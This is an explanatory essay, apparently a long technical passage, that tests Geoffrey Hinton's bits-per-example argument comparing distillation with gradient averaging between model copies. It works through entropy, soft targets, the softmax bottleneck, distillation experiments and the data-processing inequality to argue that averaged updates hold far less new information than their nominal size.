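# Distillation versus gradient averaging: the bits-per-example argument about how AI copies share knowledge

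## The argument and the two methods it compares

Distillation and gradient averaging are two ways to transfer what one neural network has learned to another. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In averaging, several identical copies of a network learn from different data, and every copy then applies the average of the changes they all computed. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that averaging is enormously faster. He concludes that digital machines may be better learners than people, because they can average, whereas people can teach one another only by something like distillation.

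Hinton usually expresses the factor in bits, giving roughly a hundred for a sentence and a billion or a trillion for a round of averaging. Those numbers come from two kinds of counting, and it isn't clear that they measure the same thing.

### Weights, tokens and gradients

A neural network is a large calculation made of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight (or parameter), a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton described this influence as votes. When the network learns a little, a unit that used to give its neighbour 2.4 votes for switching on now gives it 2.5. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights. Hinton puts the number of weights in a large language model at roughly a trillion, and the number of connections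 in a human brain at roughly 100 trillion.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the set of all its tokens, and V is the size of that set. For any passage, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation.

Training starts from a comparison between those probabilities and the token that really did come next. The less probability the model gave to that token, the larger the error. An algorithm, backpropagation, then works back from the error through the layers of the network and finds, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. In the simplest form of training, an update moves every weight a small step against its gradient:

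new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineers choose. A gradient has one entry for each weight in the network, regardless of how much text was used to compute it.

### Bits

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among four such options takes two bits, choosing among eight takes three, and in general choosing among N takes log2 N bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 therefore takes log2(128,000), or about 17 bits.

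The more a receiver expects a token, the less it learns from it. If the receiver gave the token a probability p beforehand, the token provides log2(1/p) bits. That is one bit at a probability of 50 per cent and about 0.15 of a bit at 90 per cent. Averaged over many answers, the information cannot exceed log2 V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size.

Engineers also use the word "bit" for storage, which can cause confusion. A file of a million zeros, at 16 bits per number, has a nominal size of 16 million bits. Its information content is the number of bits by which it reduces the receiver's uncertainty, which is zero for someone who already expected a million zeros.

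### How distillation works

Rich Caruana and collaborators had shown by 2006 that a single small model could acquire the knowledge of a large collection of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, working at Google, developed the idea in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called their version distillation. They did so because a very large model, or the averaged predictions of several models, may be the best way to extract patterns from data but takes too much computation to run for millions of users.

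Distillation starts with a set of inputs, which need not come with correct answers. The teacher computes an output for each input. The student computes its own outputs for the same inputs and updates its weights by backpropagation to reduce the mismatch with the teacher's outputs. The teacher's weights do not change. The student can learn from a hard target, which is the single token or label the teacher chose, or from a soft target, which is the teacher's probability for every possible token or label.

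The two networks can differ in size and internal layout because only inputs and outputs pass between them. Hinton and colleagues recommended thinking of knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights. In one of their tests on images of handwritten digits, a small network trained alone made 146 errors. The same network made 74 when also trained to match the soft targets of a larger network, which made 67.

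### How averaging works

Averaging requires copies that start with the same weights. Each copy processes its own share of the data and calculates a change to each weight. The copies then exchange these changes, take the mean for each weight, and all apply it. This synchronisation makes the copies identical again.

Suppose three copies all have 2.4 for some weight, and their separate reading yields changes of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1. The mean is +0.1, so all three move to 2.5. The same happens for every other weight, so each copy now carries some effect of data it never read. Hinton called the procedure "very democratic" on the Big Technology podcast, in a passage included in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

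Hinton speaks sometimes of averaging gradients and sometimes of averaging weights. For K copies that begin at the same weights w and take one plain step each, there is no difference, since

(1/K) Σ (w − ηgₖ) = w − η × (1/K) Σ gₖ

where gₖ is the gradient that copy k computed. If every copy reads the same number of tokens, the right-hand side is also the step that a single copy would have taken after reading all the data itself. The equality breaks down when copies take many steps between synchronisations.

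Google was already training networks in roughly this way when Hinton and colleagues wrote about distillation, and they describe the system in the same paper. It was used to train a network to classify 100 million images under 15,000 labels, which had taken about six months. Many replicas of the network ran at once on different batches of images. Each replica computed its average gradient and sent it to a central store of weights, which sent back new values reflecting all the gradients received since it had last updated that replica. The replicas sent their gradients at different times, so they were not always identical. In the lectures, Hinton describes a tidier arrangement in which all the replicas synchronise together.

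A model might have a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and its copies might compute an update from 16 million tokens (a thousand copies with 16,000 tokens each, for example). Sending the update in its ordinary format would take 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. No other network could use it, because each number applies to one particular connection in the network that produced it.

### Hinton's argument

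Hinton set out the case in May 2023 in a public lecture at Cambridge, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The abstract appears in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which was one of the organisers. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract for a lecture at MIT, repeated most of it nearly word for word and filled in some details. Between them the two abstracts contain these premises:

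1. Digital computers let exactly the same model run on physically different pieces of hardware. They pay for this with high energy use and the need for precise manufacture.
2. A machine that learns could give up that property. It could use very low-power analogue computation that exploits the peculiarities of one particular piece of hardware, as biology does. Its knowledge would then die with the hardware.
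3. Knowledge can pass from one such machine to a younger one only if the younger machine mimics the older one's outputs, and education of this kind is "a slow and painful process".
4. Identical digital copies can each study a separate body of data and then pool the results at little cost, because every copy can adopt the mean of all their weight changes.
5. Digital computation can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware.

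Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching many transistors fully on or off. An analogue circuit can multiply by applying a voltage across a conductance, because the current that flows is the product of the two. This takes far less energy, but no two analogue devices behave quite alike, so a weight that suits one will be slightly wrong for another. Hinton calls such computation "mortal". A plainer name for a brain or device of this sort is a hardware-bound learner. Hinton told Bartlett that even a complete list of another person's connection strengths would be no use to him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently.

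The claim about backpropagation is separate from sharing, and would lend the conclusion some support even if averaging turned out to be unremarkable. The number of bits per example matters only to the contrast between imitation and averaging. Hinton has varied in how much he uses that contrast to explain. In the MIT abstract, it is the reason chatbots like GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract for a June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, it is "one reason" that large chatbots know so much. The later wording is easier to defend because it leaves room for other causes, including backpropagation.

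The argument is also loose about the boundary between imitation and averaging, which depends on whether networks match weight for weight, not on whether they are brains or machines. Two digital models with different layouts cannot average their weights any more than two people can, and the students of 2015 were digital networks that learned from digital teachers. The argument therefore involves person-to-person teaching, distillation between digital models, and averaging between copies. We can learn rather little about distillation between machines from a figure for person-to-person teaching, because a machine teacher can supply much more than a sentence.

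### The figures and how they vary

Neither the Cambridge nor the MIT abstract gives a figure in bits. The figures come from later talks, whose records vary in quality. The Bristol abstract is official. Full transcripts exist of the Bartlett interview and of one with the journalist Nicholas Thompson on 9 July 2025, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The figures from two January 2026 lectures are second-hand, taken from summaries on Stellar Moments, a site that condenses recorded talks. Its *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) covers a talk in Hobart, Australia, and a second page with the same title (2026) covers a lecture in Kingston, Ontario, which the hosts announced in Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings*.

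| Occasion | Human language | Averaging between copies | Ratio as Hinton gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol abstract, June 2025 | no figure | no figure | "millions of times" |
| Bartlett interview, 2025 | about 100 bits a sentence; perhaps 10 bits a second | trillions of bits a second | "billions of times" |
| Thompson interview, July 2025 | about 100 bits a sentence | trillions of bits, for a trillion weights | none |
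| Hobart lecture, January 2026 | about 100 bits a sentence | a billion bits | ten million |
| Queen's lecture, January 2026 | about 100 bits a sentence | no figure | "billions of times" |
| Big Technology podcast | no figure | about a trillion bits, for a trillion connections | none |

The figure for a sentence is always 100 bits, but the figure for gradient averaging varies by a factor of a thousand. A billion bits against 100 gives the Hobart ratio of ten million, and a trillion against 100 gives ten billion. The Bristol "millions" would fit the smaller figure, though the abstract doesn't show the calculation. The Bartlett interview also changes the units from bits per sentence to bits per second. A trillion bits a second against ten would give a ratio of a hundred billion, well above the "billions" that Hinton stated. "Billions" fits better if he was comparing one synchronisation with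 one sentence. These differences matter little, because the figures are round numbers for lay audiences and Hinton's point holds even if the ratio changes by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

How Hinton arrives at the large number matters more. The podcast passage makes it plain: a trillion connections, therefore of the order of a trillion bits. That is one bit per weight. With N weights, b bits for each, and s bits in a sentence, the ratio is

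ratio = (N × b) / s

and no term in it refers to what the copies learned. Double the number of weights and the ratio doubles, even if the copies read the same text as before. Copies that had read one token each would exchange a message just as long as copies that had read 16,000 each. If the data had nothing to teach them and every entry in the gradient came out at zero, they would in the ordinary format still exchange a trillion zeros, and the formula would still give ten billion.

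Hinton treats the sentence differently. According to the summary of the Queen's lecture, language carries about 6 bits per word, so 100 bits is a sentence of about 17 words. Stored as ordinary text at 8 bits a character, the same sentence would take up roughly 800 bits. The lower figure makes sense only as an estimate of information content, which is smaller because readers can partly guess what comes next. The figure for averaging isn't reduced for predictability, so the ratio divides a nominal size by an information content. The averaged update may well contain far more information than a sentence, but the ratio can't establish that, or whether the amount is a trillion bits, a million, or fewer.

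### From a sentence to a single answer

The argument is easier to test with single answers from a teacher network than with sentences, which vary in length and carry different amounts of information to different listeners. The claim is then that a student gains about log2 V bits from each answer, where V is the vocabulary size, while each copy gains billions of bits or more from each averaged update. For the trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this means 17 bits against 16 trillion, a ratio of about 940 billion. A model with only a billion weights would still exchange 16 billion bits per update.

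The logarithm comes from earlier work by Hinton. In *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on their distillation work, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean consider a network that learns to choose among N labels from hard targets. Each target puts on average "at most log N bits of constraint" on the function the network is learning. The limit is 3.3 bits for the ten handwritten digits and 13.9 bits for Google's 15,000 image labels. It grows only logarithmically with the number of labels, whereas the nominal size of an update grows in direct proportion to the number of weights. Most of the growth in the ratio as models get bigger therefore comes from the larger updates shared in gradient averaging.

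The limit is also consistent with what Hinton has since said about language. A sentence of twenty tokens can carry at most about 340 bits, and his estimate of 100 is well below that, as expected if the next word is often easy to guess. But the slides use the logarithm to show why soft targets are better than hard ones, and the lectures compare averaging with a spoken sentence. Comparing log2 V bits per answer with the size of a weight update is a reconstruction of Hinton's argument, and he is not responsible for any unfairness in that comparison.

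The comparison may be unfair because the logarithm applies only to hard targets. The slides present soft targets as the remedy, since they reveal "much more information about the function" on each training case. The 2015 paper makes the same claim for high-entropy soft targets, which spread their probability over many answers. In an abstract for a talk on the subject, in BayLearn's *Keynotes*, Hinton places most of a teacher's knowledge in the relative probabilities of extremely improbable wrong answers. His stock example is a picture of a BMW. A good network gives it only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a much larger chance than of being a carrot. A student that sees both numbers learns something about cars, trucks and vegetables that the label "BMW" alone would not have taught it. Hinton was still making the point at Queen's, where the teacher in his example supplied 32,000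 probabilities for each next token instead of one right answer. By that account, a comparison based on 17 bits per answer uses the least informative form of distillation.

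## How much a teacher's answer can tell a student

A hard target carries at most 17 bits, and most carry much less. Soft targets have no comparable maximum. A full soft target takes up about two million bits, though a student can often do just as well with a few hundred.

### The ceiling for one token

The log2(1/p) bits that a token provides are called its surprisal. If the student already knows the probability pᵢ that the teacher will choose each token i, the average surprisal, weighted by those probabilities, is the entropy:

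H = Σ pᵢ log2(1/pᵢ)

Entropy has a maximum because the average of a set of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. With the same weights, the average of 1/pᵢ is Σ pᵢ × (1/pᵢ), which comes to V, since each token in the vocabulary contributes exactly one. Therefore

H ≤ log2 V

and the two sides are equal only if every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 32,000 the ceiling is 15 bits, only two fewer than for one of 128,000.

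Individual tokens can provide more than this. A one-in-a-million token has a surprisal of 20 bits, but such tokens are too rare to raise the average. A student with badly mistaken expectations could average more than 17 bits of surprisal, but the excess would reflect its mistakes, because 17 bits are enough to identify any token in the vocabulary by number.

This ceiling applies to each token, so "bits per example" is ambiguous. An image classifier gives one label per image, so each example has one answer. For a language model, an example is a whole passage, and the teacher gives an answer at every position. The ceilings add up, so a passage of 1,000 tokens can carry at most about 17,000 bits. Counting by passage instead of by token cuts the ratio for the trillion-weight model from 940 billion to 940 million, without any change to either method.

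### Why most answers carry less

It is not unusual for a teacher to give one token a probability of 90 per cent and ten others 1 per cent each. That distribution has an entropy of 0.8 bits, less than a twentieth of the ceiling.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy in the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. They collected more than a million tokens of output from Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, as it worked on problems from a US mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.015 bits at about half of the tokens and above 0.97 bits at only a fifth. The most predictable tokens tended to complete a word, a formula or a piece of code. The least predictable were often words like "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions.

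An entropy of 0.015 bits is the average surprisal for a reader whose expectations match the model's exactly. A student's expectations usually don't. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the student's average surprisal is

Σ pᵢ log2(1/qᵢ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log2(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they move apart. Most forms of distillation train the student to reduce it. The entropy term measures the randomness in the teacher's choice, which the student's training cannot remove.

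Surprisal overstates what a student learns about its teacher. Suppose a teacher says "yes" to a question either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and the student considers the two equally likely. Either answer then has a surprisal of one bit. But a student that knew the teacher perfectly would still face an average of 0.47 bits of surprisal per answer, so on average only the remaining 0.53 bits are information about the teacher.

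Ordinary web text is less predictable than a model's reasoning. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) at Samsung Research trained language models on web text, and their better models ended with an average surprisal of 2.3 to 2.8 nats per token. A nat is the unit of surprisal when it is computed with natural logarithms, and it equals 1.44 bits, so this is roughly 3.4 to 4 bits. These figures are for the actual next token in human-written text, but they give an idea of how surprising text is to a trained model. At that rate, 1,000 tokens carry about 4,000 bits at most, against a ceiling of 17,000. Hinton's figure of 100 bits for a 17-word sentence looks about right.

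The student learns very little from much of that surprisal. When Anshumann and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights on text alone, its average surprisal fell from 2.81 nats after 10 billion tokens to 2.48 nats after 100 billion, a drop of about 12 per cent for ten times as much text. A larger model would have reduced it further, but some would remain because what people write is partly unpredictable.

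### From two million bits to ten thousand numbers

A soft target for a vocabulary of 128,000 contains 128,000 probabilities. Sent as 16-bit numbers, they take up about 2 million bits, or 120,000 times the ceiling for a hard target. A passage of 1,000 tokens takes 2 billion bits, twice the figure Hinton gave in Hobart for a round of averaging. Storage becomes a practical problem long before the end of a training run. Anshumann and colleagues put the full soft targets for a trillion tokens at 128 petabytes for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is about this size, even at one byte per probability.

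The model does not choose those 128,000 probabilities independently, however. Its last step starts from an internal vector h, a list of d numbers that summarises the passage so far. In a model with a trillion weights, d might be about 10,000. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of d weights, uᵢ. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, or logit, for that token:

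zᵢ = uᵢ · h

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The lists uᵢ are the same for every passage and only h changes, so the probabilities can vary in at most d independent ways, however large the vocabulary is. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2h, h and 0, where h is a single number. If the second token is three times as probable as the third, then exp(h) = 3, so the first token is nine times as probable as the third. The probabilities are therefore 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. A student that knows how the scores depend on h can work out all three probabilities from one ratio.

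With a longer vector, the student needs more ratios, but the method is the same. The softmax implies that log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · h, so each ratio between two probabilities gives one linear equation for h. If h has d entries, the student needs d independent equations, which it can get from the probabilities of d + 1 tokens. It can then use h to compute the probabilities of all the other tokens.

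Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, tested this on seven openly available models with internal vectors of 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. They took the log-probabilities of k tokens, solved for the internal vector and rebuilt the whole distribution from it. Once k reached d + 1, the error was negligible for all seven models. At 16 bits per number, Qwen3-8B's internal vector takes up 8,192 bytes, while its complete list of scores takes up 303,872. To save space when training its V4 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek stored the teachers' internal vectors and recomputed the scores when needed.

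For the trillion-weight model, 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each take up 160,000 bits per token, about a thirteenth of the size of the full soft target. The student also needs the teacher's lists uᵢ, 1.28 billion numbers that take up about 20 billion bits. It needs them only once, and after about 11,000 tokens the bits saved on the soft targets would equal the bits in the lists.

A student without those lists still benefits from the restriction. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, a 2026 paper, describes the bottleneck using a table with one row of scores for each passage. However many rows the table has, its rank is at most d. If d is 10,000, then once the student has seen 10,000 independent rows, every further row is a weighted sum of those rows.

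The bottleneck restricts the pattern of probabilities across the vocabulary far more than it restricts which token can be most likely. As *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out, a model with a short internal vector can still make any token the most likely one. A hard target can therefore be any token in the vocabulary and can still carry up to 17 bits.

The 160,000 bits are only the nominal size of the teacher's answer, and a student may learn less from it. A student whose probabilities already match the teacher's learns nothing, and the last few binary digits of each number may have no effect on how the student behaves. We can't work out how much a student learns by counting bits, so we need experiments to measure it.

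### The experiments of 2015

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean did the first well-known distillation experiments in their 2015 paper. Training at the time treated all wrong answers as equally bad, and Vinyals later told a reporter that they had wanted to fix this, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*. A conference rejected the paper, but other researchers had cited it more than 25,000 times by 2025.

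The useful probabilities can be very small. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For a 2 in different handwriting, these might be reversed. A student that received only hard targets, drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, would need about a million answers for the first image before it received a "3".

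Even when the student receives these probabilities directly, they are so small that they hardly affect its training. The paper's remedy is to divide every score by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. This raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 20, which the researchers used for the digits, a one-in-a-million 3 becomes half as probable as the 2, and a one-in-a-billion 7 becomes about a third as probable. The temperature makes the student's errors on unlikely labels count for more, but it adds no information because the scores themselves are the same.

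In one experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. The student then made 206 errors on the test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. Most of the errors occurred because the student, with no 3s to learn from, had learned a bias for "3" that was much too low. The bias is a fixed number that a network adds to a label's score. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the errors fell to 109, of which only 14 were on 3s. The student now recognised 98.6 per cent of the test 3s without having trained on any. It must have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

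The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test images, so the student had some help from data it should not have had. But a single number can't describe the digit. In a harder version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s and got 47.3 per cent of the test images wrong. Lowering the biases for those two digits reduced the error to 13.2 per cent, so the student recognised most images of the eight digits it had never seen.

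A speech experiment tested whether soft targets could replace data. The full training set had about 700 million examples, each a short stretch of sound with one of 14,000 labels. A network with 85 million weights, trained on the full set, labelled 58.9 per cent of the test examples correctly. Trained with hard targets on only 3 per cent of the data, the same network reached 44.5 per cent before its accuracy began to fall. With soft targets for that 3 per cent, produced by a model trained on the full set, it reached 57.0 per cent. The soft targets therefore recovered 87 per cent of the accuracy lost by using less data.

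Soft targets help in ways other than carrying extra bits, so that result doesn't measure how many extra bits they contained. Hinton and colleagues note that gradients vary much less from one example to the next with soft targets, which allows faster learning, and that soft targets keep the network from memorising a small training set. Distillation can also improve students that choose between only two labels, even though with one wrong answer there is no pattern among wrong answers to learn.

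### How fast the student's error falls

A mathematical model can separate the value of the information from these side effects. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, treat the teacher as a table with a row for each of S possible inputs and a column for each of A labels. Each entry is the probability that the teacher gives that label to that input. Inputs arrive at random, the teacher draws a label for each, and the student estimates the table after n answers. The error, which runs from 0 to 1, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for an input, averaged over inputs.

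The results depend on what the teacher supplies with each answer. The last column below shows them for a table of 1,000 inputs and 100 labels, leaving out constant factors.

| What the student receives | Worst-case error after n answers | Answers needed for an error of about 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | √(S × A / n) | 1 billion |
| The label and its probability | S × A / n | 10 million |
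| The probabilities of all labels | S / n | 100,000 |

If the teacher gives only labels, the student has to estimate each probability by counting how often that label comes up, so halving the error takes four times as many answers, as in an opinion poll. If the teacher also gives the label's probability, the student knows that entry of the table exactly after seeing the label once, and the remaining error comes from labels it has not yet seen. If the teacher gives all the probabilities, a single answer fills in the whole row, however many labels there are.

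One extra probability takes about 16 bits, but in this example it reduces the number of answers a hundredfold. A message's size in bits is evidently a poor guide to how much a student can do with it.

The student also has to use the extra number correctly. Weighting each label by its probability and then training in the usual way counts the probability twice, because likely labels already come up more often. If the teacher's probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent, a student trained this way will settle on about 94 and 6 per cent, however many answers it gets. Zhao and Zhu show that a student can avoid this bias by matching the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

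Their rates describe the worst case. When the teacher is nearly certain about every input, labels alone can also reduce the error in proportion to 1/n, because the teacher's probabilities add little to the label. A more serious limitation is that the student in this theory learns each input separately. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10⁵¹ possible passages of ten tokens, too many for any student to see. Neural networks generalise from one passage to another, so the figures in the table do not carry over to language models, though the order of the three cases probably does.

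Companies that sell access to language models decide which of these cases applies to an outside student. Zhao and Zhu observed in 2023 that OpenAI's service for GPT-4 returned only text, whereas an early service for GPT-3 had also returned the probability of each token it produced. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek supplied log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, far fewer than a student would need to reconstruct the whole distribution.

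### How many probabilities a student needs

Anshumann and colleagues wanted to store a teacher's soft targets in less space, and their experiments are the best evidence on how much of a soft target is useful. In the main series, the student had 300 million weights, the teacher had 3 billion, and training covered 10 billion tokens of web text. The student's average surprisal ended at 2.81 nats when it trained with only the actual next token as a hard target, and at 2.75 with the teacher's full soft targets.

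One way to shorten a soft target is to keep only the teacher's most probable tokens. Keeping the top 12 gave the student a loss of 2.87 nats, which is worse than training without a teacher. If those 12 tokens hold 80 per cent of the teacher's probability, training pushes the student to give them 100 per cent. The student becomes overconfident, and its loss is high whenever a rarer token comes next. Even a student trained on the top 300 tokens did not quite match one trained on the teacher's full distribution.

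Drawing tokens at random worked much better. At each position, the researchers drew 50 tokens according to the teacher's probabilities, which gave about 12 different tokens, and the student learned to match their proportions. It finished at 2.75 nats, the same as with full soft targets. A token with a probability of 1 per cent makes up 1 per cent of the draws on average, so the errors at different positions tend to cancel out. The result held for a student with 3 billion weights and a teacher with 8 billion, where random draws gave 2.35 nats and full soft targets gave 2.34.

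Each stored token takes 24 bits, of which 17 identify it and 7 record how many times it came up. Twelve tokens therefore take 288 bits, about one seven-thousandth of the nominal size of a full soft target. A passage of 1,000 tokens then takes 288,000 bits instead of 2 billion.

Fifty random draws are equivalent to fifty hard targets for one input, so a soft target in this experiment was equivalent to no more than about 50 hard ones. Its nominal size, however, is 120,000 times the maximum for a hard target. Students did nearly as well with fewer draws, reaching 2.77 nats with an average of 2.4 different tokens per position, or about 58 bits.

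The initial advantage over plain text was also small, at less than a tenth of a bit per token (2.81 versus 2.75 nats). After 100 billion tokens of training, all three kinds of student were at 2.48 nats, although those trained with a teacher still scored about one point higher on tests of language understanding. Soft targets made a much larger difference in the 2015 speech experiment, where the student had very little data. A student with plenty of text trains on many hard targets in similar contexts, and can probably learn from them much of what a soft target would have supplied in one example.

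More recent work has found that the teacher's most probable tokens alone can be enough, at least on some tests. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) at NVIDIA distilled a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights into one with 1.7 billion, using conversations that included written-out reasoning. A student that received only the top 15 of 151,936 tokens scored 47.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.4 per cent for a student that received them all. The stored targets for the top 15 took up about 1,000 bits per token of text.

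The text in this test was much more predictable than in Samsung's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The teacher's top 15 tokens held at least 99 per cent of the probability at 93 per cent of positions. The test was also less demanding, because a model can choose the right answer without having accurate probabilities for unlikely tokens. The students with 15 tokens did match the teacher's full distribution less well. Every distilled student also scored lower on MMLU-Pro than the 1.7-billion-weight model had before distillation. Since the full soft targets did not improve the score, it isn't very informative that a shortened version did no worse.

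Rare tokens also mattered in a way that averages would not show. Qwen3 uses special tokens to mark the beginning and end of its reasoning, and Ghita and Desai had to add these to the 15 tokens because students without them often failed to finish reasoning. When they distilled Nemotron, a model from another family, students learned to end their reasoning properly if they received the top 131 tokens, but never if they received only the top 13 or 26.

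Khanbayov and Kurban describe a problem with training a student on only the teacher's top tokens. The usual method rescales the teacher's and the student's probabilities for those tokens so that each set sums to one, then compares the two sets. The comparison depends only on the ratios among the kept tokens, so a student can get a perfect score whether it gives all the other tokens 20 per cent of its probability or 60 per cent, and training does not correct the difference. In their experiment with Llama models and the top 256 tokens, the teacher gave 2.2 per cent of its probability to the remaining tokens. The student ended up giving them 7.8 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for a student trained on all the teacher's probabilities.

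When students learned from existing text, the student's size limited how closely it matched its teacher more than the size of the teacher's message did. Increasing the number of tokens from 64 to 1,024 reduced the divergence between a student with 0.6 billion weights and its teacher from 0.83 to 0.73. With a student of 1.7 billion weights, the divergence was 0.43 with only 64 tokens.

The results were very different when the student learned from text it had written itself. Where the teacher was more certain than usual, the top 100 tokens did nearly as well as the full vocabulary, with a divergence of 0.45 against 0.42. Where the teacher was less certain, the divergence was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full vocabulary. A shortened soft target therefore loses most where the teacher's probability is spread over many tokens, which is also where a single hard target leaves out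 the most.

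## How much new information an averaged update holds

A copy that receives an averaged update already has the weights the other copies used to compute it. Given the text they read, it could compute the same update itself, so the update can't contain more new information than the text. For the trillion-weight model, that limits the new information to about 270 million bits, roughly 60,000 times less than the update's nominal size of 16 trillion bits.

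### The size of the message

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the data that machines exchange while training large models, gives the size of a gradient as the number of weights times the storage each value takes. In its example, eight processors each hold a copy of a model with 128 million weights. Each processor works through 65,536 tokens, for a total of 524,288, and they then average their gradients, which are 256 megabytes each.

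At 17 bits per token, the 524,288 tokens of text take up 1.1 megabytes, about 230 times less than the gradient. The gap is wider for large models, because the number of weights has grown faster than the number of tokens per update. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that each update used 67 million tokens.

| Model | Weights | Tokens per update | Update, at 16 bits per weight | Text, at 17 bits per token | Ratio |
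|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Avesani and colleagues | 128 million | 524,288 | 2 billion bits | 8.9 million bits | 230 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.2 million | 2.8 trillion bits | 54 million bits | 51,000 |
| Illustrative model | 1 trillion | 16 million | 16 trillion bits | 272 million bits | 59,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 67 million | 16.6 trillion bits | 1.1 billion bits | 15,000 |

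The 16 and 17 nearly cancel, so the ratio is roughly the number of weights per token of text. It also depends on the number format. The Kimi Team accumulated gradients in 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much space as 16-bit numbers for the same text.

### Why an update can't hold more than its text

Suppose one copy of a model has read either passage A or passage B, with equal probability. A second copy with the same weights, told the two options, can compute the gradient for each passage in advance. When the two-terabyte update arrives, the second copy only has to check which of the two gradients it matches, so the update provides one bit of new information.

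The same reasoning works for any number of passages. If training involves no random choices, each batch of text produces exactly one gradient, so there can't be more possible gradients than possible batches. A trillion 16-bit numbers have 2 to the power of 16 trillion possible combinations, but only a tiny fraction of them could result from a batch of 16 million tokens.

The general rule is the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

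I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning Y. If someone computes Z from Y, without any further access to X, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing can lose information about the original, but it can't add any. For a gradient G, computed from shared weights w and a batch D of n tokens, this gives

I(D; G | w) ≤ H(D | w) ≤ n log2 V

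The "| w" means the receiver already has the weights. The first inequality means the gradient can't reveal more information than the receiver's uncertainty about the batch. The second limits that uncertainty to 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. Each token counts only once, even though the model both predicts it and uses it to predict later tokens.

The inequality also applies to the text's information about the world. If a batch contains evidence about the boiling point of a new compound, the gradient can't contain better evidence than the batch does.

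Averaging adds another stage of processing, because the copies first compute gradients from their batches and then average them. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the data processing inequality to show that an averaged model contains no more information about one participant's data than that participant's own model did. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on people's phones or other devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) had already applied the inequality to updates in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the Google paper that introduced the term "federated learning". They concluded that updates can never contain more information than the raw training data and "will generally contain much less".

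Averaging loses the record of which copy read which passage, because a mean is the same whatever order its terms come in. If the 16 million tokens come as 4,000 passages of 4,000 tokens each, the order of the passages accounts for about 42,000 bits. That is negligible beside 272 million bits, but rounding may lose much more, as may averaging passages whose effects on the weights partly cancel.

### The example in numbers

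For 16 million tokens, the limit is

16,000,000 × 17 = 272 million bits

or 34 megabytes. The update's nominal size is 59,000 times larger. Spread evenly over the model, 272 million bits would be one bit for every 3,700 weights. Hinton's own conversion, at one bit per weight, is lower than the nominal size, but for this batch it is still 3,700 times too high.

The receiving copy is a trained language model and can predict many of the tokens, so its average surprisal on the text gives an upper limit on H(D | w) much lower than 17 bits per token.

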